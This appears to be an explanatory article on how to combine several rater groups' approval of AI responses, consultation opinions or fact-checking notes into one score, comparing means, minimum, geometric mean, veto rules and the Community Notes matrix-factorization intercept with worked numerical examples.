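# Mean, minimum, geometric mean and intercept: how to summarise approval across groups of raters

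## Four ways to turn several groups' approval into one score

Platforms, pollsters and researchers often ask many people to rate the same piece of text, then have to combine the ratings into one score. The text may be an AI model's reply to a political question, a statement submitted to an online consultation, or a fact-checking note proposed for a social media post. Here, "item" means any such text. If the raters mostly want the same thing, a plain average is enough. Choosing a score is harder when the raters belong to groups that disagree with each other. One item may delight a large group and irritate a small one, while another gets mild approval from both, and the ratings alone don't determine which item is better.

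Someone still has to choose how to combine the groups' ratings, because the ratings feed a decision. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 people in the United States rate AI responses on 20 contested issues such as abortion and gun control. Each prompt had eight candidate responses, and the researchers wanted the one that does best with both sides. Organisers of online consultations face longer lists. In the data that Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) used for *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, a single question about protests drew 306 different opinions. That is far more than any participant will read, so a facilitator or an algorithm has to pick a handful. On social media the decision is yes or no, which requires a score to compare with a threshold. X shows a note publicly under a post if enough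 contributors with different points of view rate it helpful, and Meta's *Community Notes* similarly require agreement among contributors who normally disagree.

If every group likes one response better than another, any reasonable formula for combining the groups' approval ranks that response higher. Stray and colleagues use a term from economics, the Pareto frontier, for the set of responses where no alternative raises one side's approval without lowering the other's. The choice of formula matters when groups disagree about which of two responses is better.

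### Where the groups come from

Some studies use declared groups, sorting raters by information the raters supply themselves. Stray and colleagues asked each participant a standard survey question on the issue (for abortion, whether it should be legal) and split them into "for" and "against" by the answer, so the same person can be in the larger camp on one issue and the smaller camp on the next. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, worked with peacebuilders in three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, sorted participants in a discussion of campus protests into left, centre and right by how they described their own politics.

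Those descriptions had five levels, from very liberal to very conservative, so the researchers could have used five groups instead of three. The choice of groups affects the scores. A broad group's approval rate is a weighted average of its subgroups' rates, so splitting a group can only lower the lowest approval rate among the groups or leave it unchanged.

Other systems learn the groups from voting patterns. Polis, an open-source polling tool, sorts participants into clusters whose members vote alike. It uses k-means, a simple clustering method, and chooses the number of clusters using a statistic that measures how cleanly they separate. *Opinion Groups*, part of the documentation from The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, says there is no one right way to do this. The distinction between declared and learned groups is also not always clear. The Computational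 Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* mentions groups defined by people's responses to a few hand-picked comments, which is close to what Stray and colleagues did with their survey questions.

Community Notes, the note-writing feature on X, places raters along a continuous scale of viewpoint instead of dividing them into groups. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) described the algorithm, which replaced an earlier supermajority vote, in *Birdwatch* (the feature's name when X was still Twitter). The designers saw the continuous scale as an advantage, since any division into clusters brings its own assumptions.

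Declared groups are easy to explain to outsiders, but people have to disclose their politics or nationality, and, as Hafid and colleagues point out, the resulting scores depend on how good those labels are. The labels may also be wrong for the topic. Revel and colleagues give the example of a platform that hosts one argument about New York City's budget and another about a basketball game between the Celtics and the Knicks. The groups that matter in the first argument are no use in the second. Learned groups adapt to the topic but are less stable. If enough people change their votes on other items, the clusters shift, which can change an item's score even though nobody has changed their mind about it.

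### The formulas

Suppose there are $k$ groups and $N$ raters in total. Group $g$ has $n_g$ raters, and $a_g$ is its approval rate for an item, a number between 0 and 1.

Two common choices for $a_g$ are the share of the group who approve and the group's average rating on a scale from 0 to 1. Stray and colleagues used the average. Their participants said how far they agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response", and the five possible answers counted as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Two groups can have the same average but different shares who approve. For example, a group in which everyone picks the middle answer and a group split evenly between strong approval and strong disapproval both average 0.5, but the share who approve is zero in the first group and a half in the second.

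In this invented example, group A contains 70% of the raters and group B the other 30%, and both rate three AI responses to the same question. Response P gets approval from 96% of A and 40% of B, Q from 85% and 58%, and R from 68% and 66%. P might be a response that argues A's case, and R a cautious one that about two thirds of each group find acceptable. None of the three beats another in both groups, so the Pareto test does not rank them.

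The person-weighted mean counts every rater equally:

$$\text{person-weighted mean} = \sum_{g=1}^{k} \frac{n_g}{N}\, a_g$$

For P this gives 0.7 × 0.96 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.792. Polling everybody and ignoring the groups would give the same figure, with 792 of 1,000 raters approving. Ranking by the raw number of approvals, which Revel and colleagues call the engagement score, produces the same order if every rater has voted on every item. Otherwise, a raw count also favours items that more people happened to see.

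The group-weighted mean counts every group equally, whatever its size:

$$\text{group-weighted mean} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g=1}^{k} a_g$$

P now gets (0.96 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.680, because the 300 members of B together count as much as the 700 members of A.

The minimum is the approval rate of the least satisfied group:

$$\text{minimum} = \min_{g}\, a_g$$

For P, the minimum is B's 0.40, and A's higher approval has no effect on it. Konya and colleagues call this score max-min agreement, while Revel and colleagues call it maximin diverse approval. Like the group-weighted mean, it does not depend on group size. Konya and colleagues wanted this because they expected unequal turnout from the sides of the conflict, did not want to turn anyone away to balance it, and still needed each side to have equitable influence on the result. Stray and colleagues also treat the two sides of an issue as equals,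 but note that someone might prefer approval in proportion to the number of people on each side.

The geometric mean multiplies the groups' approval rates and takes the $k$-th root:

$$\text{geometric mean} = \left(\prod_{g=1}^{k} a_g\right)^{1/k}$$

P's geometric mean is the square root of 0.96 × 0.40, which is 0.620. Polis uses the product without taking the root and calls it group-informed consensus. Omitting the root doesn't change the ranking for a fixed set of groups, but it makes scores hard to compare between polls with different numbers of groups. An item with 70% approval in every group has a product of 0.49 with two groups and 0.343 with three, while its geometric mean is 0.70 in both cases. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* presents the product as a guard against the tyranny of the majority, because even one small group united against a comment can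 keep it from scoring high.

Community Notes uses the intercept, which comes from a statistical model of individual ratings. It measures how much more helpful raters find a note than their general leniency and viewpoints would predict. Group approval rates alone aren't enough to calculate it, so the table below has no column for it.

| Response | Approval in A (70% of raters) | Approval in B (30% of raters) | Person-weighted mean | Group-weighted mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
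|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 96% | 40% | **.792** | .680 | .620 | .40 |
| Q | 85% | 58% | .769 | **.715** | **.702** | .58 |
| R | 68% | 66% | .674 | .670 | .670 | **.66** |

The four scores rank the responses differently. From best to worst, the person-weighted mean ranks them P, Q, R; the group-weighted mean Q, P, R; the geometric mean Q, R, P; and the minimum R, Q, P. The group-weighted mean and the geometric mean both put Q first but differ on second place, which would matter to an organiser who had room for two responses.

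Among 1,000 raters, moving from P to R loses 196 approvals in group A and gains 78 in group B. The person-weighted mean reflects the net loss of 118 approvals, while the minimum reflects only group B's rise from 40% to 66%.

R's score is nearly the same in every column, while P's ranges from .40 to .792. When every group approves of an item at the same rate, all four formulas return that rate, so the choice of formula makes a large difference only for items that divide the groups.

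Stray and colleagues' own rule, maximum equal approval, is similar to the minimum. It picks the response on the Pareto frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides, which here is R, with a gap of two points. The restriction to the frontier is essential because a response that both sides detest also has a small gap. If a response on the frontier has exactly equal approval from both sides, the smallest-gap rule and the minimum both select it. With only a handful of responses, the two rules can differ. For example, if one response has 70% approval from one side and 62% from the other, and a second has 60% and 66%, the smallest-gap rule picks the second and the minimum picks the first.

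### Bridging and proportional representation

Bridging means ranking items by whether people who usually disagree both approve of them. The minimum, the geometric mean and the intercept are all attempts at it. The person-weighted mean is not, and the group-weighted mean is at best a partial one, because high approval in one group can still make up for low approval in another.

Bridging was in use before it had that name. Konya and colleagues trace the first implementation to YourView, an Australian policy forum, in 2012, and the designers of Polis and Community Notes later arrived at their own versions. Aviv Ovadya set out the general case in May 2022 in the Belfer Center's *Bridging-Based Ranking*, where he argued that engagement-based ranking of social media feeds rewards divisive behaviour with attention. Wojcik and colleagues, who were building the Birdwatch algorithm at about the same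 time, adopted the term. Advocates of bridging want to increase trust and understanding across divides. Approval from several groups is a measurable proxy for that, but an imperfect one, because two hostile groups can both approve of a platitude.

Bridging differs from proportional representation, which requires a set of selected items, taken together, to give each group a share that matches its size. Revel and colleagues describe a world of 100 people in which 60 approve of one set of ten items and the other 40 approve of a separate set of ten. Choosing the ten items with the most approvals takes all of them from the first set and leaves 40 people with nothing they approve of. A proportional selection takes six from the first set and four from the second. Bridging scores cannot distinguish between the 20 items, because each has zero approval in one of the two groups, which makes its minimum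 and geometric mean zero.

Even when some items have support on both sides, bridging can leave people out. In another of Revel and colleagues' examples, a platform chooses three comments for six users, half of them red and half blue. The three comments with the highest minimum approval all appeal to the same two people, one from each side. The other two reds both approve of a different comment, and the other two blues both approve of yet another, but neither comment is chosen. Justified representation, a requirement from voting theory, rules this out. It requires that if a platform picks $s$ items for $n$ users, then in any group of at least $n/s$ users who all approve of the same item, at least one member must approve of a chosen item.

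Revel and colleagues tested the requirement on comments about campus protests from Remesh, a platform for large online discussions, choosing eight comments for each of ten questions. Ranking by minimum approval left 15% of users without a single selected comment they approved of, hardly better than the 18% under a raw count of approvals. Adding justified representation as a constraint reduced these figures to 4% and 5%, respectively. The constraint only slightly reduced the selected comments' summed minimum approval, which was on average 1.06 times as high without it. In theory, it could have been up to eight times as high. On the more controversial questions in Remesh data, Hafid and colleagues similarly found that bridging represented more people than the raw count did, but usually fewer than the proportional rules. Both studies relied on Remesh's statistical estimates for most of the votes,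 since no participant rates every comment, but Hafid and colleagues found the same pattern in a British online citizens' assembly for which they had all the votes.

Proportionality requires several places to divide among groups. When an AI model gives one answer, or a platform decides on one note, $s$ is 1, and justified representation requires nothing unless some item has every user's approval. Such decisions therefore need a score for the single item, which means choosing between formulas like those in the table.

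## What the formulas imply for majorities, minorities and group size

Choosing between these formulas involves two decisions: how much each group counts, and how heavily to penalise a gap between groups. The weighted power mean makes both explicit:

$$M_\alpha = \left(\sum_{g=1}^{k} w_g\, a_g^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

Here $w_g$ is the weight of group $g$, and the weights add up to 1. Economists call $\alpha \ge 0$ the degree of inequality aversion. At $\alpha = 0$, the formula gives the person-weighted mean if groups are weighted by their share of raters, and the group-weighted mean if they are weighted equally. With equal weights, the formula approaches the geometric mean as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and the minimum as $\alpha$ grows without limit.

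The economist Anthony Atkinson used such a parameter in 1970 to measure income inequality. *The Atkinson Inequality Measure and Inequality Aversion* (2019) describes the equally distributed equivalent, which makes his results easy to read. This is the income that, if everybody had it, would be as good as the actual unequal incomes. Power means of approval rates can be read in the same way. For example, 96% of group A and 40% of group B approve of response P, which gives a geometric mean of 0.620. At $\alpha = 1$, P is therefore as good as a response that 62% of each group approve of. The equivalent is 68% under the group-weighted mean and 40% under the minimum.

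With equal weights, Q comes first at every $\alpha$ up to about 3.7, and R comes first above that. R therefore wins only with much more aversion to inequality than the geometric mean implies. P comes second only when $\alpha$ is below about 0.17.

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) used the equal-weight family to choose AI-written consensus statements for small groups, in effect treating each person as a group of one. A model predicted how much each person would agree with 16 candidate statements, and the system selected the candidate with the highest score for a given $\alpha$. The researchers compared different values of $\alpha$ and found no reliable difference in participants' average or minimum agreement. One possible reason is that all the candidates were attempts at consensus.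 If few candidates divide a group, most values of $\alpha$ will select the same one.

There is also a theoretical reason to use this family. The economist Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, derives it from a short list of conditions, which translate to approval rates as follows:

- Raising any group's approval raises the score, and swapping the groups' labels doesn't change it.
- If a group approves of two items equally, its approval rate has no effect on which of them ranks higher.
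- Multiplying every approval rate by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged.
- Moving approval from a more satisfied group to a less satisfied one, so that the total stays the same and the gap narrows, never lowers the score.

The only continuous rankings that meet all these conditions are the equal-weight power means with finite $\alpha$. The condition on multiplying every rate is perhaps the easiest to doubt, since a designer might worry more about a gap when the less satisfied group is at 10% than at 60%. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) proposes formulas in which aversion to inequality can change with the level of welfare.

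The minimum, which is only a limit of the family, fails the condition about unaffected groups. Suppose a third group approves of P, Q and R at 30% each. It has no stake in the choice, but now all three responses have a minimum of 0.30, so they tie. The usual fix is leximin, which compares the lowest rates, then the second-lowest if those are tied, and so on. It would restore the order R, Q, P.

### Arguments from welfare economics

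Averaging people's welfare is the utilitarian rule. The economist John Harsanyi, its best-known modern defender, and the philosopher John Rawls, its best-known critic, both asked what rule people would agree on if they didn't know what position in society they would occupy. As *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) recounts, Harsanyi concluded that everyone would choose the utilitarian rule, while Rawls concluded that they would choose to judge a society by its worst-off members.

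In the running example, someone with an equal chance of being any of the 1,000 raters has a 79.2% chance of approving of P, compared with 76.9% for Q and 67.4% for R. Harsanyi's reasoning therefore favours P and the person-weighted mean. It doesn't support the group-weighted mean, which gives each member of B more than twice the influence of a member of A. The case for weighting groups equally is that the groups themselves are the parties to the decision. Konya and colleagues treated the Israeli and Palestinian sides in their dialogues this way.

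The main objection to a mean is that it doesn't guarantee any group a minimum level of approval. A response that everyone in A and no one in B approves of has a person-weighted mean of 0.70, higher than R's 0.674. Its group-weighted mean is only 0.50, the lowest score of the four, but group weighting doesn't guarantee a minimum either. With ten groups, an item that nine unanimously approve of and the tenth unanimously rejects has a group-weighted mean of 0.90.

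Rawls thought that people who didn't know their own position would guard against the worst one. He also argued that sacrificing the worst-off person's interests because others gain more treats that person merely as a means. Harsanyi replied in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that nobody sensible decides by looking only at the worst outcome. Under that rule, a New Yorker with a dull local job offer and an excellent one in Chicago would have to take the dull job, because the plane to Chicago might crash. He was more disturbed that the principle gives the worst-off person's interests absolute priority, however slight they are and however much everyone else stands to lose.

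The same objection applies to approval rates. Suppose 95% of A and 50% of B approve of one response, and 51% of each group approve of another. The minimum ranks the second response higher. Switching to it loses 308 approvals in A and gains three in B.

Harsanyi accepted that the two theories would give similar advice in most everyday situations. Where they differ, Moulin suggests that the choice between them depends on what is at stake, using the example of a town deciding where to put a public facility. For a swimming pool, he finds it more appealing to minimise total travel, even if that leaves an isolated resident with a long journey. A post office or police station meets a basic need, which strengthens the case for minimising the longest journey instead. Approval rates don't record whether the people who disapprove are missing something they need or something they would merely like.

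The geometric mean corresponds to the Nash product, named after John Nash's solution for how two parties should divide the gains from a bargain. Moulin calls it a sensible compromise between the utilitarian and egalitarian rules. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) points out that it has diminishing returns, so each extra point of approval adds less when the group's approval is already high.

The geometric mean is the only score here whose ranking never changes when all of one group's ratings are lowered by the same proportion. Suppose the approval rates are average ratings, and B's members rate so harshly that all of B's averages are halved. Every geometric mean falls by the same proportion, so the order is still Q, R, P, but the group-weighted mean now puts P first, with 0.580 to Q's 0.570. The minimum still puts R first, but halving only A's ratings would put Q first, because A would then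 be the less satisfied group for both options, at 0.425 for Q and 0.34 for R.

This advantage depends on having a meaningful zero. When $a_g$ is the share of a group who approve, zero means that nobody approves. When it is an average rating, the position of zero depends on the number the researchers gave to the lowest answer. Suppose two groups give one item average ratings of 0.90 and 0.30, and another item 0.55 and 0.50. On a scale from 0 to 1, the products are 0.270 and 0.275, so the second item ranks higher. If the same five answers are numbered 1 to 5 instead, the averages become 4.6 and 2.2 for the first item and 3.2 and 3.0 for the second. The products are then 10.12 and 9.60, so the first item ranks higher. Changing the scale does not alter how the group-weighted mean or the minimum ranks the two items.

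The geometric mean can't distinguish between items that have no approval at all in at least one group. They all score zero, even if one has 99% approval in every other group and another has 1%.

Some common data can't support the egalitarian formulas. Developers often collect preferences by showing each person two AI responses and asking which is better. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), one such comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. In both cases, people choose each response half the time. The Nash product would favour a broadly acceptable response over a polarising one, but developers can't tell the two apart from these data.

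### How much of A's approval one point of B's is worth

The formulas are easier to compare as exchange rates. For a small change, the number of points of A's approval that one point of B's can replace, leaving the score unchanged, is

$$\frac{w_B}{w_A}\left(\frac{a_A}{a_B}\right)^{\alpha}$$

| Score | At P (96%, 40%) | At Q (85%, 58%) | At R (68%, 66%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-weighted mean | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
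| Group-weighted mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 2.40 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Power mean with α = 2, equal weights | 5.76 | 2.15 | 1.06 |
| Minimum | any amount | any amount | any amount |

Under the arithmetic means, a point of B's approval always has the same value relative to a point of A's. Under the geometric mean, its relative value depends on the gap between the two groups, so a point from B counts 2.4 times as much as a point from A at P but barely more at R. Under the minimum, a rise in B's approval from 40% to 41% would increase the score even if A's fell from 96% to 41%.

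These rates explain the rankings. Moving from P to Q lowers A's approval by 0.61 points for each point that B gains. This move lowers the person-weighted mean, in which a point of B's approval counts for only 0.43 points of A's, but raises every other score. Moving from Q to R lowers A's approval by 2.1 points for each point that B gains. The geometric mean's rate is never higher than 1.47 between those two responses, so Q still ranks first under that score.

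The rates change when counted in people instead of percentage points, because one point is seven raters in A and three in B. At P, one more approval in B raises the person-weighted mean as much as one more in A, the group-weighted mean as much as 2.3 more in A, and the geometric mean as much as 5.6 more in A.

### How few people can hold a score down

Suppose 950 of the 1,000 raters are in one group and 50 are in another, and everyone in the larger group approves of an item.

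| Score | 26 of the 50 disapprove | All 50 disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| Person-weighted mean | .974 | .950 |
| Group-weighted mean | .740 | .500 |
| Geometric mean | .693 | 0 |
| Minimum | .480 | 0 |

If an item needs a score of at least 50%, 26 of the 50 people in the smaller group can keep it out under the minimum by objecting. Their objections lower the person-weighted mean by only 2.6 points. Under the geometric mean, 38 of the 50 would have to object. With five groups instead of two, 49 would have to object, because each group's approval then has a smaller effect on the score. Neither arithmetic mean would fall below 50% even if all 50 objected.

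Under the minimum, the number of people needed for a veto depends on the size of their group, not on the total number of raters. In a group of 500 it takes 251 people, and in a group of ten it takes six. The minimum therefore gives the most power per person to members of the smallest group that the organisers recognise. The organisers may want this if the group is a small nation at a peace negotiation, but it is harder to defend if the group is a cluster that an algorithm found in recent votes. A small group's approval rate is also more prone to sampling error.

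### Redrawing the groups

Suppose an analyst divides B into two halves with identical opinions, each containing 15% of the raters. No individual rating has changed.

| Response | Person-weighted mean | Group-weighted mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | **.792** | .587 | .536 | .40 |
| Q | .769 | **.670** | .659 | .58 |
| R | .674 | .667 | **.667** | **.66** |

The person-weighted mean and the minimum do not change. The geometric mean now ranks R first instead of Q, because two of the three factors in the product reflect B's opinions. Under the group-weighted mean, P drops from second to third.

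Dividing A into identical halves has the opposite effect. The group-weighted mean then puts P first, with 0.773 to Q's 0.760. An analyst who controls the division can decide whether P or Q ranks first under the group-weighted mean, and whether Q or R does under the geometric mean. The minimum is sure to stay the same only when the parts have the same opinions. If B's 40% approval of P came from one half at 70% and the other at 10%, separating them would cut P's minimum to 0.10.

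*From Group Recommendations to Group Formation* (Basu Roy, Lakshmanan and Liu, 2015) studies the deliberate use of this freedom in recommender systems that suggest music or films to several people at once. The software chose groups to make total satisfaction as high as possible, defining each group's satisfaction as either a sum or a minimum. Finding the best division is NP-hard, meaning that no fast exact method is known, but the paper's approximate methods found groups with high satisfaction on large sets of film and music ratings. Each group in the paper received its own recommendations, whereas here everyone gets the same item, but in both settings the score depends on how the groups are drawn.

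Without the root, the product also shrinks as groups are added. Splitting B in two lowers R's product from 0.449 to 0.296, so a fixed pass mark would become stricter whenever the clustering algorithm found another group.

One remedy is to weight the geometric mean by group size, raising each approval rate to the power $n_g/N$. Splitting B into two identical halves then doesn't change the result. In the original example, the weighted mean is 0.758 for Q, 0.738 for P and 0.674 for R. At P, a one-point rise in B's approval increases the weighted mean as much as a rise of about 1.03 points in A's.

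Groups can also be weighted somewhere between equally and in full proportion to size. *Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) characterises solutions in which a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to a constant exponent. An exponent of 0 treats all groups equally, and an exponent of 1 makes influence proportional to size. With an exponent of one half, splitting a group into equal halves multiplies its combined bargaining power by about 1.41. Splitting has no effect only when the exponent is 1.

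Each group still has a veto at zero when the geometric mean is weighted by group size. With groups of 950 and 50, an item approved by everyone in the larger group and only one person in the smaller group has a weighted geometric mean of 0.82. If that one person changes their mind, the score drops to zero.

### Vetoes in proportion to size

Voting theorists have devised rules that let a minority block some items, in proportion to its size. In *Computing the Proportional Veto Core*, Ianovski and Kondratev describe the underlying conflict between finding a candidate that is good for as many voters as possible and avoiding one that is overly bad for some of them.

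Moulin proposed the basic rule in 1981. Each of $N$ raters ranks the same list of $m$ items. A coalition $T$ of raters blocks an item if there is a set $S$ of other items that every member of $T$ ranks above it, and

$$\frac{|T|}{N} > 1 - \frac{|S|}{m}$$

The proportional veto core consists of the items that no coalition blocks. Moulin proved that it always contains at least one.

With 1,000 raters and eight AI responses, 126 people who agree on which response is worst can block it. If 300 people all rank the same two responses last, they can block both, because they all prefer the other six and their share of the raters, 0.30, is greater than 1 − 6/8. A coalition of 26 people can't block anything unless there are at least 39 responses.

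A coalition can be any set of raters, so nobody has to define groups beforehand, and dividing B on paper has no effect. However, a coalition's members must agree on a set of better items, and every rater must rank the whole list, which is reasonable for eight responses but not for the 306 opinions in the protest data that Hafid and colleagues used.

Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025), in *k-ApprovalVeto*, analyse a family of rules that runs from strong majority rule to Moulin's proportional veto. Every rater first gives one point to each of their top $k$ items. The raters then cast $k$ vetoes each, one at a time. Each veto removes a point from the rater's lowest-ranked remaining item. If that item already has no points, it drops out and the veto moves up to the next. Whatever remains at the end wins. The result can depend on the order of the vetoes, so Kizilkaya and Kempe study every item that could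 win under some order.

In one of the paper's examples, seven raters rank three items in the order a, b, c and five rank them b, a, c. Only a can win at $k = 2$, but either a or b can win at $k = 3$ because the majority of seven is no longer large enough to rule out the minority's favourite.

Raising $k$ strengthens the rule's guaranteed protection for minorities. With 1,000 raters and eight items, $k = 1$ guarantees a coalition the power to block its shared worst item only if the coalition is a majority. At $k = 4$ the coalition needs 201 people, and at $k = 8$ it needs 126.

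A larger $k$ gives a weaker guarantee for raters as a whole. Kizilkaya and Kempe treat opinions as positions in space, so that a rater is worse off the farther the winner is from their own position. They compare the raters' total distance to the winner with the total for the best possible item. In the worst case the ratio is 3 at $k = 1$, which is the best any non-random rule can guarantee when it sees only rankings. With eight items it rises to 9 at $k = 4$ and 15 at $k = 8$. These worst-case ratios are not estimates of what usually happens.

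When all the raters cast their vetoes simultaneously, the $k = 1$ rule can also declare a tie between two items even though everyone prefers the same one. Rossi (2026), in *Regularizing the Veto Core*, shows that adding a small enough amount to every item's initial weight removes this flaw without making the worst case any worse. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends the veto idea from choosing a single winner to choosing several items, and *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) extends it to ranking a whole list.

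Most rating systems in this field collect approvals instead of rankings, and converting approvals into rankings is risky. Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong (2025), in *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots*, give an example with four items (a, b, c and d) and three voters, who approve of b and c, b and d, and c and d respectively. If an analyst fills in the rest of each ranking arbitrarily, each voter may veto an item that the other two like, leaving only a, which nobody approves of.

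Under the alternative, a group's protection depends on how many items its members accept. Suppose every member of a group approves of at least a share $s$ of the list. If the item with the most approvals wins, any such group with more than $1/(1+s)$ of the voters is sure to include someone who approves of the winner. The best possible rule lowers that threshold to $1-s$. It is also a scoring rule, but the weight of each approval depends on how many items the voter accepts.

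For a group whose members each approve of half the items, the threshold is two thirds of the voters under total approvals and one half under the best rule. Under total approvals, an item that nobody in the group approves of can win even if the group makes up almost two thirds of the voters. This can happen if the group spreads its approvals evenly over the other items while all the remaining voters approve only of the winner. A group with 30% of the voters, like B, gets a guarantee from the best rule only if its members each approve of more than 70% of the items, and even then the guarantee is only that at least one member approves of the winner.

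Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, combine rankings with approvals to decide which items a society should consent to. The answer can be all of them, some or none. In their version of Moulin's rule, nobody can help to block an item that they approve of. This protects minorities but doesn't stop an item with very little support from passing. The authors' preferred rule, the approval-weighted veto core, compares the size of the blocking coalition with the number of people who approve of the item, not with the number of raters. A coalition $T$ of people who disapprove blocks the item if

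$$\frac{|T|}{\text{number who approve}} > 1 - \frac{|S|}{m}$$

where $S$ is the set of items that every member of $T$ ranks above it. Any item that passes has the approval of at least half the raters. In the hardest case for the coalition, everyone outside it approves of the item, and its power is $|T|/(N-|T|)$ of the list. Of 1,000 raters, 26 have a veto over about 2.7% of the items, 300 over 43%, and 499 over nearly all of them. Small minorities thus have almost exactly their proportional share, and the power to block rises faster as a coalition approaches a majority.

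Dong and colleagues tested the rules on several datasets, including 319 cases in which people ranked four AI responses to an ethical prompt and could mark any of them as unacceptable. In 50 of these cases, requiring majority approval let through at least one response that violated proportional minority protection. In 52, the adapted version of Moulin's rule let through at least one response without majority approval. The approval-weighted rule never did either, as the theory guarantees, and it accepted roughly as many responses as the majority requirement did.

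All of these vetoes depend on a list of alternatives. If a platform judges one fact-checking note on its own, $m$ is 1 and $S$ is empty. No coalition can then block the note under Moulin's rule. The approval-weighted rule becomes ordinary majority voting, blocking the note only if more people disapprove than approve.

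## What the matrix-factorization intercept measures

Community Notes works from individual ratings, and most raters never see most notes. In the pilot data that Wojcik and colleagues used, the average note had 10 ratings and the average rater had rated 21 notes. Matrix factorization handles these gaps by assigning every rater and every item a few numbers that together reproduce the existing ratings as closely as possible. Film recommenders use such numbers to predict what each customer will enjoy, whereas Community Notes uses one of them, the note's intercept, as a single score for the note across all raters.

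### The model

A rating of "Helpful" counts as 1, "Somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "Not helpful" as 0. The model predicts rater $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The global mean $\mu$ is the same for every rating. The rater intercept $i_u$ measures how lenient the rater is, and $i_n$ is the note's intercept. The factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on the main axis of disagreement. Their product raises the prediction when the two factors have the same sign and lowers it when the signs differ. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.17, a slightly lenient rater has an intercept of 0.10 and a factor of 0.5, and a note has an intercept of 0.40 and a factor of −0.3. The predicted rating is 0.17 + 0.10 + 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.52.

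The model learns the axis from the ratings alone. On X, this axis is largely political. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) describes negative rater factors as left-leaning rating patterns and positive ones as right-leaning.

The algorithm chooses all these numbers to minimise a penalized squared error, summed over the existing ratings:

$$\sum_{(u,n)} \Big[(r_{un}-\hat r_{un})^2 + 0.15\,(i_u^2+i_n^2+\mu^2) + 0.03\,(f_u^2+f_n^2)\Big]$$

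The first term measures how badly the predictions fit the ratings. The other two are the regularization, which penalizes large intercepts and factors. The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, so where viewpoint can explain a pattern of ratings, the model mostly uses the factors. Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty on intercepts because they thought publishing a poor note was worse than missing a good one. In their version, a note with an intercept of at least 0.40 was labelled "Helpful" and shown publicly. A note at −0.08 or below was labelled "Not Helpful", and anything in between needed more ratings.

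They also fitted the model twice. After the first fit, they removed raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, and those who had written too many poor notes. This removed about half of the raters and ratings, so the final intercepts describe opinion only among the remaining raters.

The penalty also explains why the global mean is far below the average rating. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, put $\mu$ at 0.17 in X's data, where about 60% of all ratings are "Helpful". The mean rater intercept adds another 0.17, and the rest of a typical rating has to come from the note's intercept and the factors. Rater intercepts can change over time. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) followed contributors who rated notes before and after the new algorithm was introduced in March 2022,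 and found that they became modestly more selective.

*Two Fault Lines* (2026), which refitted the model to X's public data with two factors instead of one, confirms that the intercept is what separates published notes from rejected ones. The first factor was no help, ranking a random published note above a random rejected one only 44% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

### The intercept as the height of a line

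If the raters' factors and intercepts (their leniency) are already known, scoring a note means fitting a straight line. Each rating gives one point, with the rater's factor on the horizontal axis and the rating minus $\mu$ and the rater's intercept on the vertical axis. The slope of the best-fitting line is the note's factor, and the line's height where the rater factor is zero is the note's intercept.

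A note that right-leaning raters like and left-leaning raters reject gives a steep upward line, while a note that everybody likes gives a high, flat one. In both cases the intercept estimates how a rater with a factor of zero would rate the note, even if no such rater exists.

The penalties pull the line's slope and its height at zero towards zero. Write $x$ for a rater's factor and $y$ for the rating after the subtraction, and let a bar denote an average over the note's ratings. The intercept is then

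$$i_n = \frac{(\overline{x^2}+0.03)\,\bar y - \bar x\,\overline{xy}}{1.15\,(\overline{x^2}+0.03) - \bar x^{\,2}}$$

When the raters' factors average zero, this reduces to $\bar y / 1.15$, which is the average adjusted rating shrunk by about 13%.

### Two groups of raters

Suppose P, Q and R from the earlier example are fact-checking notes, and every rating is either "Helpful" or "Not helpful". Everyone in group A has a factor of +0.5, everyone in group B has a factor of −0.5, $\mu$ is 0.17, and every rater intercept is zero. It is reasonable to hold the raters' factors and intercepts fixed when the raters have rated many other notes, since rating one more hardly changes those values.

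If the groups supply equal numbers of ratings, P's average rating is (0.96 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.68, and its intercept is (0.68 − 0.17) / 1.15 = 0.443. The first row of the table gives the results for all three notes. The other rows use the original 70/30 split between A and B and move the zero point while keeping the groups the same distance apart.

| Ratings from A and B | Factors of A and B | P (96%, 40%) | Q (85%, 58%) | R (68%, 66%) |
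|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | +0.5, −0.5 | .443 | **.474** | .435 |
| 70/30 | +0.5, −0.5 | .446 | **.470** | .426 |
| 70/30 | +0.3, −0.7 | **.541** | .521 | .438 |
| 70/30 | +0.7, −0.3 | .341 | **.404** | .398 |

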